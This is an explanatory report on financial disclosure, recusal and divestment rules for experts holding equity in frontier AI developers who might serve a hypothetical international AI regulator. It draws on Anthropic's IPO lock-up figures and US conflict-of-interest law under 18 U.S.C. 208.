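# Financial disclosure and divestment rules for AI experts who hold shares in AI developers

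## Why is lab equity a problem for an AI regulator, and what can be done about it?

Financial disclosure rules require public officials to report what they own, and divestment rules require them to give up some of it. Governments use both to keep officials' private wealth from influencing their decisions. The same issue now arises in AI, because many of the people best able to judge the most advanced AI systems own part of the companies that build them. A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lab equity is any ownership stake in a frontier developer, including shares, stock options (rights to buy shares at a set price), restricted stock units (promises to deliver shares once the holder meets certain conditions, usually working for the company for a set time) and similar rights.

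An international agency that regulated frontier AI developers would want to hire some of the experts who hold equity in them. It would have to decide whether those experts may keep their equity and, if so, what they may work on.

No international AI regulator exists. OpenAI favours one but treats it as something for the future. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organization that could, among other things, help the world slow frontier development when needed. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but its job is to synthesize research and publish reports (Oweke, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The evidence on how financial rules would work at an AI agency therefore comes from national governments and from international bodies with other jobs.

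### What the agency might decide

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would write safety standards for frontier AI, check companies and data centres against them, and help spread the technology's benefits. Belfield expects the agency to bring national rules into line, and those rules could come to require a regulator's approval before a company starts a very large training run and again before it releases a potentially dangerous model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

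Shareholders have a financial stake in the regulator's decisions. A late licence delays revenue from a model the developer has already paid to train. A bad evaluation result can lead to more tests or a weaker product. An inspector who finds an unapproved training run can stop it. Safety thresholds may matter most, because the agency's choice of cut-off determines which companies face the other controls at all. Regulators have mostly based these thresholds on the amount of computation used in training.

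Belfield contrasts this agency with a rival proposal for one that would certify countries and leave the firms to national regulators. Officials at the rival agency might be only slightly further removed from any one firm's share price, because Belfield also suggests barring countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. Refusing to certify a country would then hit every developer there at once.

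A government decision has already disrupted an AI developer's business. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers to comply. According to the Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company described this in the prospectus for its share sale and warned investors that it could happen again, although the government had since lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November, so there is no stock-market price from those weeks to show how the restrictions affected the value of its shares.

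### A worked example

Suppose that an expert holds $20 million of stock in a listed developer and sits on the panel that decides whether its next model may go on sale. The panel votes for a delay, and the share price falls by 3%. The expert's loss is the value of the holding times the fall:

$20,000,000 × 0.03 = $600,000

An Under-Secretary-General, one of the most senior ranks in the United Nations, earns a base salary of $239,200 a year before the UN's internal tax and $173,372 after it, according to *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* (2026) from the ICSC, the commission that oversees UN pay. One vote has therefore cost the expert two and a half years of gross salary, or about three and a half years of net. UN staff also receive a cost-of-living supplement called post adjustment, which *Post adjustment classification memo for January 2026* (Pagan, 2026) treats as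 separate from base salary. Even if this supplement were as large as the net salary, the loss would still equal about 1.7 years of pay.

The $20 million holding is an illustration, not an average. The loss is proportional to the holding, so someone with $50,000 of the same stock loses $1,500. This is why many ethics codes have a de minimis threshold, below which a holding is considered too small to matter.

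A 3% move is modest by the standards of these shares. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that Anthropic's shares fell by more than 10% on their second day of trading, amid a wider sell-off in AI stocks. On a $20 million holding, that is a loss of over $2 million in a day. Swings of this size also make the conflict hard to police afterwards, because nobody could reliably separate a 3% regulatory effect from the noise and show what a given vote had cost or earned the expert who cast it. The expert, though, could make a fair guess beforehand about which vote would cost them more.

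Money is probably not the main motive for many people who have $20 million and accept a UN salary. But the agency can't verify applicants' motives when it hires, and a company that loses a decision, or a government that already distrusts the agency, has no reason to trust those motives. Whether sums like these bias expert judgement is an empirical question with its own research literature.

An expert's shares can create an incentive to be strict as well as lenient. Suppose the panel delays a rival developer's model, and some of the rival's customers move to the developer whose stock the expert owns. If the expert holds $20 million of that stock and it rises by 1%, the expert gains $200,000. A strict vote therefore doesn't prove that the expert is disinterested.

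When a rule binds the whole industry, it is unclear even which way an expert's shares would bias them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared an essay calling for significant federal regulation of AI, and the company's stock soared the same day, as Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*. The rise was 11.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026), and the plan included outside testing, audits and limits on the speed of development. The shares may have risen for other reasons, but the rise casts some doubt on the assumption that regulation must cost shareholders money. A regulator also can't let the expert vote and then discount the vote for a presumed bias unless it knows which way the bias runs.

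### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

The standard vocabulary comes from the guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD 2003), which are still in force. Under them, an official has a conflict of interest when private interests "could improperly influence" the performance of official duties. Because improper influence need only be possible, an evaluator who owns Anthropic stock and tests an Anthropic model has an actual conflict even if the test is honest. If the stock does corrupt the result, the OECD treats the case as misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption rather than a conflict of interest.

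A potential conflict is one that would arise if the official's duties changed. If the same stockholder managed the agency's office leases, they would have only a potential conflict, which would become actual when they moved to model testing.

An apparent conflict exists when an official's private interests seem able to influence the work but in fact are not. For example, an evaluator may have sold every share last year but still appear on an old list of shareholders. In training slides from July 2026, the OECD (2026) calls this a "perceived" conflict and asks what a reasonable observer could think. The evaluator has nothing left to sell, so the only remedy is to publish proof of the sale. An agency that kept all its ethics records secret could not show the public that a conflict was only apparent.

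### What selling the shares leaves in place

The OECD counts personal affiliations and family interests as private interests, alongside financial ones. It also notes that officials who negotiate their next job while still in office are widely thought to have a conflict. Someone who joins the agency from a frontier developer may have close friends on the team whose model is under review and may hope to go back, and selling their stock changes neither. The OECD's *Conflict of interest* page acknowledges that moves between industry and government bring in skills and knowledge, but most member countries do not know whether they are controlling the risks of these moves.

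Beliefs are even harder to deal with. An expert's belief that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, or that people die with every month of delay, may influence a vote more than any number of shares. Beliefs can also conflict with financial interests. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary. Many of the signatories presumably hold lab equity, and a slowdown might well reduce its value.

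That is some evidence that shareholders can argue against their own financial interests, but it's fairly weak. The statement asked for tools, not a slowdown, and signing it took little defiance because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the same message. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* recounts that both companies had also called for a possible slowdown in June, while filing to sell shares to the public. An agency can't order experts to give up their opinions, and it wouldn't want experts without any, but it can put people who disagree on the same panel. Financial rules deal with financial interests, which are the easiest part of the problem to check.

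### Five tools

Ethics systems mostly rely on five instruments. They differ a good deal in what they do to the incentive in the worked example.

| Tool | What it does to the incentive | Cost to the expert | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: reporting one's financial interests, to an ethics office in confidence or to the public | Leaves it whole, but lets others watch for its effects | Privacy | Staff to read and check the reports |
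| Recusal: taking no part in a matter that affects one's own interests | Leaves the stake whole, but removes the chance to act on it | A narrower job | The expert's judgement on exactly those matters |
| Blind trust: an independent trustee manages and trades the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds | Weakens it only as the trustee replaces the original shares, since the owner knows what went in | Fees and loss of control | Vetting the trustee and the terms |
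| Divestment: disposing of the interest so that it can no longer influence the holder | Removes it | Any future rise in the shares, and perhaps a tax bill | Candidates who refuse to sell, or cannot |
| Waiver: written permission to act in a matter despite a financial interest in it | Leaves it whole, and lets the holder act | Little, beyond public criticism | Credibility, if outsiders doubt the reasons |

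A waiver is an exception to the other four, and the OECD does not include it among its ways of resolving a conflict. Its list does include some simpler measures, such as moving the official to other duties, cutting off access to certain documents and, as a last resort, resignation. The OECD also says that declaring an interest does not in itself resolve the conflict, and that the official's organization still has to deal with it.

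Recusal is often an easy compromise in a large industry, but it suits frontier AI poorly. The OECD recommends it for conflicts that are unlikely to recur often, and conflicts would recur often in frontier AI because there are so few companies. Belfield reckons that international governance could concentrate on five to ten. If company-specific decisions fell evenly among them, an expert with stock in one would have to stand aside from perhaps a tenth to a fifth of those decisions. The expert would also have a conflict in decisions about the other companies, since a ruling against a rival can raise the value of the expert's stock. A recusal rule that covered rivals too would leave the expert with almost nothing to decide.

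Divestment avoids that problem, but the agency may lose the candidate. The OECD warns that too strict an approach may deter some people from seeking public office.

### Who the rules would cover

The rules for people who work with the agency should probably vary by role, although a single rule would be simple to write. People in different roles have different powers over a developer and give up different amounts to take the post.

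The agency head is involved in nearly everything the agency does, so recusal would leave little of the job to do. Outsiders will also look at the head's finances first. The OECD advises that public disclosure suits senior officials better, while for junior officials a report to their own management is more likely to be enough.

Permanent staff write the standards and run the evaluations. Their duties are fairly predictable, and a manager can often move someone to another file. They also stay for years, which makes a one-off sale of shares easier to justify than for a short appointment.

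Lab equity can bias an inspector's judgement, and it can also tempt them to trade on secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier developers, with read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. An inspector with that access would know about a failed training run or a startling success well before investors did. Recusal from decisions does not remove the temptation to trade on such knowledge, because inspectors may make few decisions but still learn a great deal. There might also be many such posts to fill. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre. There are far fewer AI companies to visit, but some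 inspectors must be able to read training logs, and many of the people who can do so learned how at a frontier developer.

Seconded staff are on loan from another employer, usually for a fixed period, and expect to return to it. If that employer is a frontier developer, they may hold equity that is still vesting, meaning that they gain full ownership of it over time and normally forfeit the unvested part if they leave the company. They can't sell the unvested part, so the agency would have to keep them away from decisions about the industry, persuade them to give up that equity, or decline the secondment.

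Part-time advisers have the least formal power and the strongest reasons to keep their other jobs. By Oweke's count, four of the forty experts on the UN's AI panel hold their main post at a large US technology company. Member governments set the rules of procedure for the UN's climate panel, including those on conflicts of interest. The resolution that set up the AI panel left these rules open, so the panel's chairs and vice-chairs have to write them. Disclosure and occasional recusal may well be enough for a panel that only publishes reports. But an adviser whose opinion decides whether a model gets its licence is closer to a member of staff, even if the contract calls the post advisory.

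## How much lab equity do AI researchers hold, and can they sell it?

The best evidence on how much equity AI researchers hold comes from Anthropic, which had to publish how many shares it had promised its staff when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. At the offer price, those promises were worth about $232.5 billion. Contracts stop the staff from selling most of these shares for months. If an international agency hired one of them in January and asked for a full sale by February, the recruit could not comply.

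### Shares, options, RSUs and profit units

Someone who holds a share already owns a piece of the company. People who own listed shares can normally sell them on any day the exchange is open.

An option lets its holder buy a share at a set price, called the exercise price, which is usually the share's estimated value when the company granted the option. Even after an option vests, the holder generally can't sell it, and has to buy the share at the exercise price and sell that instead. Anthropic's outstanding options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so at the $83 offer price the average option was worth about $80.

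Newer options have higher exercise prices, which makes their value much more sensitive to the share price. Suppose the exercise price is $70 and the share costs $83. The option is worth $13 (ignoring the extra value of being able to wait). If a regulator's delay then takes 3% off the share price, the share loses $2.49, and so does the option:

$2.49 ÷ $13 ≈ 19%

If a decision lowered the share price by 3%, an official with $1 million of these options would lose about $190,000, while an owner of $1 million of ordinary shares would lose $30,000. Disclosure forms should therefore require the number of options and their exercise price as well as their value.

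The holder of a restricted stock unit (RSU) pays no exercise price but has nothing to sell until the company delivers the share. Profit units are a claim on a company's profits rather than its stock, so a rule that mentioned only "shares" would not cover them. OpenAI paid staff in profit units before its 2025 restructuring, and holders could sell them only when the company arranged a sale.

Vested equity can still be subject to a lock-up, a contract that bars existing holders from selling for a set time after a company lists. US securities law can also restrict sales. A model prospectus section from the law firm Cooley classes shares from options and RSUs as "restricted securities", which holders can sell to the public only if the company registers them or an exemption applies.

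### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its IPO (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on Wednesday 18 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) gives the first day of trading as Thursday 19 November. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) mistakenly refers to a Wednesday IPO, probably because the shares were priced that day. The lock-up periods also run from the pricing date.

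EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) takes the staff figures from the final prospectus. Options covered 1,774,342,693 shares and RSUs another 1,026,660,010. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, which gives the average that many newspapers printed:

(1,774,342,693 + 1,026,660,010) × $83 ≈ $232.5 billion

$232.5 billion ÷ 5,300 ≈ $43.9 million

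### Why the average misleads

Staff would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise all the options, which reduces the total by only 2%. The RSUs account for much more, about $85 billion, and none had met their service condition on 19 November. Subtracting the RSUs and the exercise costs lowers the average to about $26.8 million before tax. Some of the options may also be unvested.

Former employees may hold some of the options. If so, the total includes their equity but the 5,300 excludes them, which raises the average.

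The two pools also leave out shares that staff already own outright, which is an error in the other direction. The lock-up terms give a rough idea of how many. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a first-day limit of 10% on the locked-up holdings of non-founder directors and officers and of current and former employees and consultants. The final prospectus put the number of shares they could sell that day at up to 315 million. If that is the full 10%, the group holds about 3.15 billion shares, options and RSUs, compared with 2.8 billion in the two pools.

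The biggest problem with the mean is that early hires pull it up. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports a model by the investment firm Hill in which nearly every employee has more than $1 million in equity, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, and about 600 have more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half of the 5,300 employees, the median employee would have roughly $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean.

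That is still more than forty years of an Under-Secretary-General's gross salary. An agency would probably want experienced people, who are more likely to have joined early and to hold far more than the median.

News reports differ on how many Anthropic employees passed $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) cites CNBC for "at least 400" early hires. Four days later, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gave Hill's estimate of 598 non-founder employees at the $83 price. Both figures could be right, since 400 is a minimum, but the prospectus gives only totals, so nobody outside the company can check either one. A similar figure in 财富中文网 (2026), the Chinese edition of Fortune, is for SpaceX, where it reported that about 400 current and former staff hold more than $100 million each.

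These figures change with the share price. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day and $88.30 on its second. That fall cut the value of the two pools by about $25 billion, or $4.7 million per employee.

### When Anthropic's staff can sell

MarketWatch sets out the timetable from the prospectus. The dates from December to February fall 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after 18 November.

| Date | Shares that holders become free to sell | Running total |
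|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 (first trading day) | Up to 315 million, all from non-founder directors and officers and current and former staff and consultants | 0.3 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million | 0.6 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million | 0.9 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million | 1.3 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million | 1.6 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion | 3.3 billion |
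| Further dates after each earnings report, roughly two weeks apart, over about a year | The rest | 15.5 billion |

The 15.5 billion is more than the 13.4 billion shares that existed after the offering because it includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue for options, RSUs and convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares).

Outside investors may be the main sellers on the four dates between December and February. According to Fore, non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% becomes eligible after the 2026 results. A researcher who owns 100,000 fully vested shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, and joins an agency in January could have sold 10,000 shares in November and can sell another 35,000 after the results. The other 55,000, worth about $4.6 million, stay locked until later in 2027, even if the researcher has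 left Anthropic, because the lock-up also covers former staff.

Ethics rules often set a deadline for selling shares, and this lock-up could easily outlast it. The agency would have to keep the researcher out of some decisions in the meantime, or persuade Anthropic and its underwriters to release the shares early. Asking for early release would be awkward, since the agency would be seeking a favour from a company it regulates.

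### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Someone who leaves before their equity vests usually loses it, whereas a lock-up only delays a sale. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had worked there for four months and that staff have to stay for six before any equity vests. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

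Because Coxon forfeited equity, it is hard to argue that he was protecting his wealth. But he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. An agency that hired him would have to deal with that stake, including in decisions about Anthropic, because it is OpenAI's rival. Axios also notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon's case shows that some people will give up equity for their beliefs, but it doesn't show how many would do so for a job at an agency.

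Many Anthropic employees would forfeit a lot by leaving now. Their unvested RSUs alone average about $16 million per employee at the offer price, although this is another mean and the typical loss may be much smaller. An agency could reduce these losses by letting recruits start after their next vesting date. A two-month delay would have let the first part of Coxon's equity vest.

### The co-founders' pledges

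Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, each stake is worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, which Fore estimates could come to more than $100 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has argued that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away their wealth and their power.

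The pledges would do little to reduce a conflict of interest. A co-founder who kept the remaining 20% would still have about $4 billion in Anthropic stock, and co-founders still own the pledged shares until they transfer them. Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors give up ownership but advise on the grants. He still votes those shares, which are less than 2% of the shares listed under his name.

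Sales at the listing barely reduced the co-founders' holdings either. Lichtenberg reports that the October filing named all seven as sellers, but all the selling shareholders together sold only 23.6 million shares. Even if the co-founders sold all of those, that would be 1.4% of what they held.

The co-founders' control of the company doesn't depend on these shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to any money. It is held by a company that the co-founders own. On an ethics form that covered only financial value, the share would be listed as worth zero. The filing also describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can choose a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic evidently thinks that some of the people who oversee it should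 have no money at stake, and an agency could reasonably require the same of its own senior officials.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is still private. It filed for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it would not list this year, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. In November it reportedly raised $11 billion from private investors at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

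OpenAI's staff depend mostly on share sales that the company organizes. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees in a deal that came to light in August 2026. Investors had bought $6.6 billion of staff shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Some employees also sell through private deals, but these can require the company's consent. Before Anthropic listed, for instance, it warned against unapproved transfers of its stock, according to Forge, a marketplace for private shares.

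An official with OpenAI shares might be able to sell them only when OpenAI allows it. If OpenAI bought the shares itself, it would be paying an official who regulates it, at a price it had helped set. An agency could still accept such a sale if the official got the same terms as everyone else and had not yet started work.

Selling early can also mean missing later gains. The August buyback valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and the November valuation was 47% higher. Anthropic staff had a similar choice in February, when *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) described a planned sale of $5 billion to $6 billion for current and former employees. 金融界 notes that they sold less than investors wanted to buy, possibly because some expected a better price after the listing. The offer price was indeed higher, valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed.

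### Developers inside larger companies

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX listed in June. Existing shareholders sold nothing in the offering itself, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. The listing made millionaires of thousands of current and former employees, including welders, as Fortune (2026) reported. A welder who has spent a career on rockets now owns lab equity, whether or not they have ever used Grok.

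Google pays DeepMind researchers partly in stock of its parent company, Alphabet, and Meta pays its AI staff partly in Meta stock. Both stocks are publicly traded, so a researcher can usually sell vested shares within days. Their prices also depend on advertising and other businesses, so a ruling on one AI model would probably affect them less than it would affect the price of Anthropic's shares. This is some reason to set a higher de minimis threshold for Alphabet stock, although a large enough holding would offset the smaller price effect.

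These companies also own parts of one another. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies' stakes before the listing. Google then bought more Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the offering. Other buyers included Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. A DeepMind evaluator who holds Alphabet stock therefore also has a small indirect stake in Anthropic, a competitor. If the evaluator reviewed an Anthropic model, it would be hard to tell whether a favorable or unfavorable result would benefit them financially.

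Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, also trades there. An international agency would presumably recruit Chinese experts and would need to count stock in these companies as lab equity too, or its rules would fall mainly on Americans.

### Holders outside the labs

A rule that covered only developers' current employees would miss many owners. Former employees also hold shares, and OpenAI included them in its buyback. So do consultants, some of whom may be professors who have never been on a developer's staff.

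Professors who own part of a start-up can also acquire lab equity if a frontier developer buys the start-up with its own stock. If the developer is instead the start-up's largest customer, the professor owns no lab equity but still has a financial reason to want the developer to do well. Disclosure forms would need a separate question about customers to capture this interest.

Reported holdings can include a spouse's equity. The figure for Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, includes about 264,500 options and RSUs that belong to her spouse, worth roughly $22 million at the offer price before exercise costs. An agency that asked only about an official's own accounts would miss such a holding, and an official could comply with a rule on personal ownership by giving shares to a spouse.

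Early investors often own their stakes through a fund, which makes the amounts harder to trace. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's venture capital firm, put $435 million into Anthropic, and Cameron values that stake at around $7 billion. Kutcher's own share of the firm is not public. An adviser with money in such a fund might not know their exact exposure, so the agency would have to ask the fund's managers.

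Some people depend on a lab's share price without owning any shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. If the co-founders keep their pledges, charities will receive more. A safety researcher whose salary came from these donations could truthfully declare no lab equity and still lose their job if Anthropic's shares collapsed.

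## What must US officials disclose, and when must they stand aside?

US officials may own equity in AI developers unless their own agency bans it. Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title makes it a crime for most executive branch officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, so recusal is the default remedy for a conflict. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 and the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act also require officials to report what they own. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities in the 119th Congress* (2026) identifies these as the two current disclosure laws.

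### The elements of the crime

Section 208 applies when officials take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The regulations that interpret the statute, *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2009), add that the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. Prosecutors don't have to show that the interest changed the decision, so an evaluator who owns a large block of Anthropic stock breaks the law by testing an Anthropic model, even if the test is fair.

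**Personal and substantial participation.** Officials participate personally in a matter when they decide, recommend, investigate or advise on it, or when they directly and actively supervise someone else's work on it. Their contribution must also be significant. In one of the regulations' examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may still tell the investigators how many staff they can hire, because that is a side issue. By the same reasoning, an engineer who chooses the tests at an AI agency would be participating substantially, while someone who books the test team's flights would not.

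A **particular matter** must focus on specific people or companies, or on a distinct class of them. A licence application clearly qualifies, and so does a rule for a single industry. Under the regulations, for example, a rule for meat-packing companies qualifies, but workplace safety rules for every employer in the country are too broad. A safety standard for frontier developers looks much more like the meat-packing rule, especially as there are so few frontier developers.

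Broad policy can also contain a particular matter. For example, a section that limits drug prices is a particular matter, even if the proposal containing it would reform all of health care and is not one itself. An official with shares in an AI lab could therefore discuss a bill on AI and employment across the economy, but would have to stand aside from discussion of a clause on the largest training runs.

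A matter has a **direct and predictable effect** on an official's finances only if there is a close causal link between the two and a real possibility of gain or loss. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant. For example, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency who will receive a $500 monthly pension from a waste company may check whether the company follows the rules, because nothing suggests that the checks would affect its ability to pay the pension. An official who held shares in the company could not rely on this reasoning, because the value of shares depends on how well the company does.

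**Other people's interests.** The law treats the interests of an official's spouse, minor children and general partners as the official's own. It does the same for the interests of any organization the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and of any person or organization with whom the official is negotiating or has arranged a future job. A researcher on secondment with a promised job to return to would presumably have such an arrangement, but one who only hopes that OpenAI will take them back would not. Adult children, siblings and unmarried partners are not on the list.

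A spouse's job at an affected company does not always give an official a financial interest under section 208. The regulations describe a government lawyer whose spouse works for one of the companies the lawyer is suing. The lawyer has no financial interest in the case because the spouse has a fixed salary, no stock and no profit-linked bonus, and works in a division that the case does not affect. This exception would help few couples in AI, because frontier developers pay many of their staff partly in equity.

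Section 209 of the same title generally bars officials from taking outside pay for government work, but lets them stay in a former employer's stock bonus plan. This exception doesn't permit them to work on matters that affect the stock.

### Penalties, and who is exempt

The maximum prison sentence is one year, or five years if the official acted willfully, and a court can impose a fine as well or instead. The government can also sue for a civil penalty. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* provisions on penalties, the maximum is $50,000 per violation, or the payment the official accepted for the conduct if that is larger. The expert with $20 million of stock in the earlier example lost $600,000 on one vote, so a $50,000 penalty alone would be a weak deterrent, though the threat of prison is presumably a stronger one.

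A conviction can also hurt the company, because once it is final, the head of the agency may cancel a licence or ruling connected with the crime. A frontier developer could lose permission to sell a model because an official failed to disclose shares, so the developer has a reason to check.

Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, counts two for the 2026 fiscal year. Officials may mostly comply, or prosecutors may seldom find out when they don't.

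The President, the Vice President, members of Congress and federal judges are exempt, under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title. They still have to file financial reports, but the people with the most power over AI policy can legally make decisions that affect their own shares in AI labs. An international agency would have a similar gap if its ethics code bound its staff but not the national delegates on its governing board.

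### Small holdings and funds

The regulations exempt holdings that are too small or too indirect to matter. When officials check whether their holdings are within the size limit, they must include shares owned by their spouse and minor children.

| What the family owns | The matter | Most they can own |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares in a company that is a party | Specific parties, such as a licence for one model | $15,000 across all the parties |
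| Listed shares in companies that the matter affects but that are not parties | Specific parties | $25,000 in all affected companies, including the parties |
| Listed shares in the industry | A general matter, such as a safety standard for all frontier developers | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total |
| A diversified mutual fund | Any matter that affects companies in the fund | No limit |
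| A sector mutual fund | A company in the fund's sector | $50,000 across all funds in that sector |
| A sector mutual fund | A company outside the fund's sector | No limit |

These limits are old, and inflation has made them a good deal stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) dates the last amendment of the securities exemption to 2002. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which sets ethics rules for the executive branch, lists no change to it among its rules from February 2023 to March 2026.

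US law already addresses the problem of shares in a rival through the $25,000 limit for non-parties. In the regulations' example, a member of a drug advisory committee reviews a new lung cancer drug while owning $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug. The member may take part because the holding is under $25,000, but would need a waiver if it were $30,000. The outcome is less clear in AI, where several companies sell similar models and an ethics officer might not be able to predict which of them would gain from a rival's delay.

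Under these rules, a mutual fund is diversified if it has no stated policy of concentrating on a single industry, business or foreign country, or on the bonds of a single US state. An official with $1 million in a broad US fund could therefore evaluate Google's models. If Alphabet made up 5% of the fund, the official would have an indirect stake of $50,000, more than three times the limit for owning the shares directly. The exemption is still sensible, because a 3% fall in Alphabet's price would cost this official $1,500, or 0.15% of the investment, and the alternative is to bar everyone with ordinary retirement savings.

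Funds that specialize in AI are harder to classify. In September 2024 the Office of Government Ethics issued guidance on when a "thematic" fund counts as a sector fund. The office's *Use OGE Confidential Financial Disclosure Resources this Filing Season* (2026) notes that a fund must register under the Investment Company Act of 1940 to qualify for an exemption. Private funds rarely register, so venture capital funds generally get no exemption. An adviser with money in a venture fund that owns Anthropic stock would have to stand aside or seek a waiver.

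An agency can also set a stricter rule, in which case the general exemptions no longer apply. For example, the agency that supervises national banks bars certain employees from owning bank stock. If one of them buys $2,000 of it, the $15,000 exemption does not apply, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*.

### How a stock-market listing changes an expert's position

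The exemption for shares covers only publicly traded ones, which the regulations define as those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on a US exchange. Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, an official with a single Anthropic share had to stay out of any particular matter that would affect its value. Now an official can own about 180 of them at the offer price and still work on a matter to which Anthropic is a party:

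$15,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 180

Few of Anthropic's own staff would qualify. Their average equity of $43.9 million is far above the limit:

$43,900,000 ÷ $15,000 ≈ 2,900

Even the median of roughly $10 million is more than 650 times the limit. Much of this equity may not qualify for the exemption at any value. The regulations define a security as common or preferred stock, certain bonds or a limited partnership interest, and mention neither options nor RSUs. On that wording, an official with $5,000 of unexercised Anthropic options would have to stand aside, but one with $14,000 of Anthropic shares would not.

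A rising share price can also push an official over the $15,000 limit. Someone who bought 180 shares at the offer price had about $17,500 of stock by the end of the first day's trading. The regulations give the example of an employee whose stock rises to $17,500 while they are monitoring the company's contract. As soon as the employee knows, they must stop work on the matter, sell the excess or seek a waiver. The regulations suggest a standing order with a broker to sell whenever the holding passes the limit. Such an order wouldn't work for former Anthropic staff whose shares are still under a lock-up.

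OpenAI is still private, so its shares get no exemption. Neither do shares that trade only in Hong Kong, such as those of Zhipu and MiniMax. However, *Public Financial Disclosure*, an OGE guide, explains that American depositary receipts, which represent foreign shares, can qualify for the exemption if they are registered in the US and trade on a national exchange. An international agency could hardly copy a rule that exempts $15,000 of Alphabet stock but not $500 of MiniMax. It would need its own list of acceptable exchanges, or a single low limit for all lab equity.

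### Two kinds of waiver

Any official covered by section 208 can apply for a waiver under subsection (b)(1). The official has to describe the matter, disclose the financial interest in full and get written permission before starting work. The person responsible for appointing them must find that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise their work.

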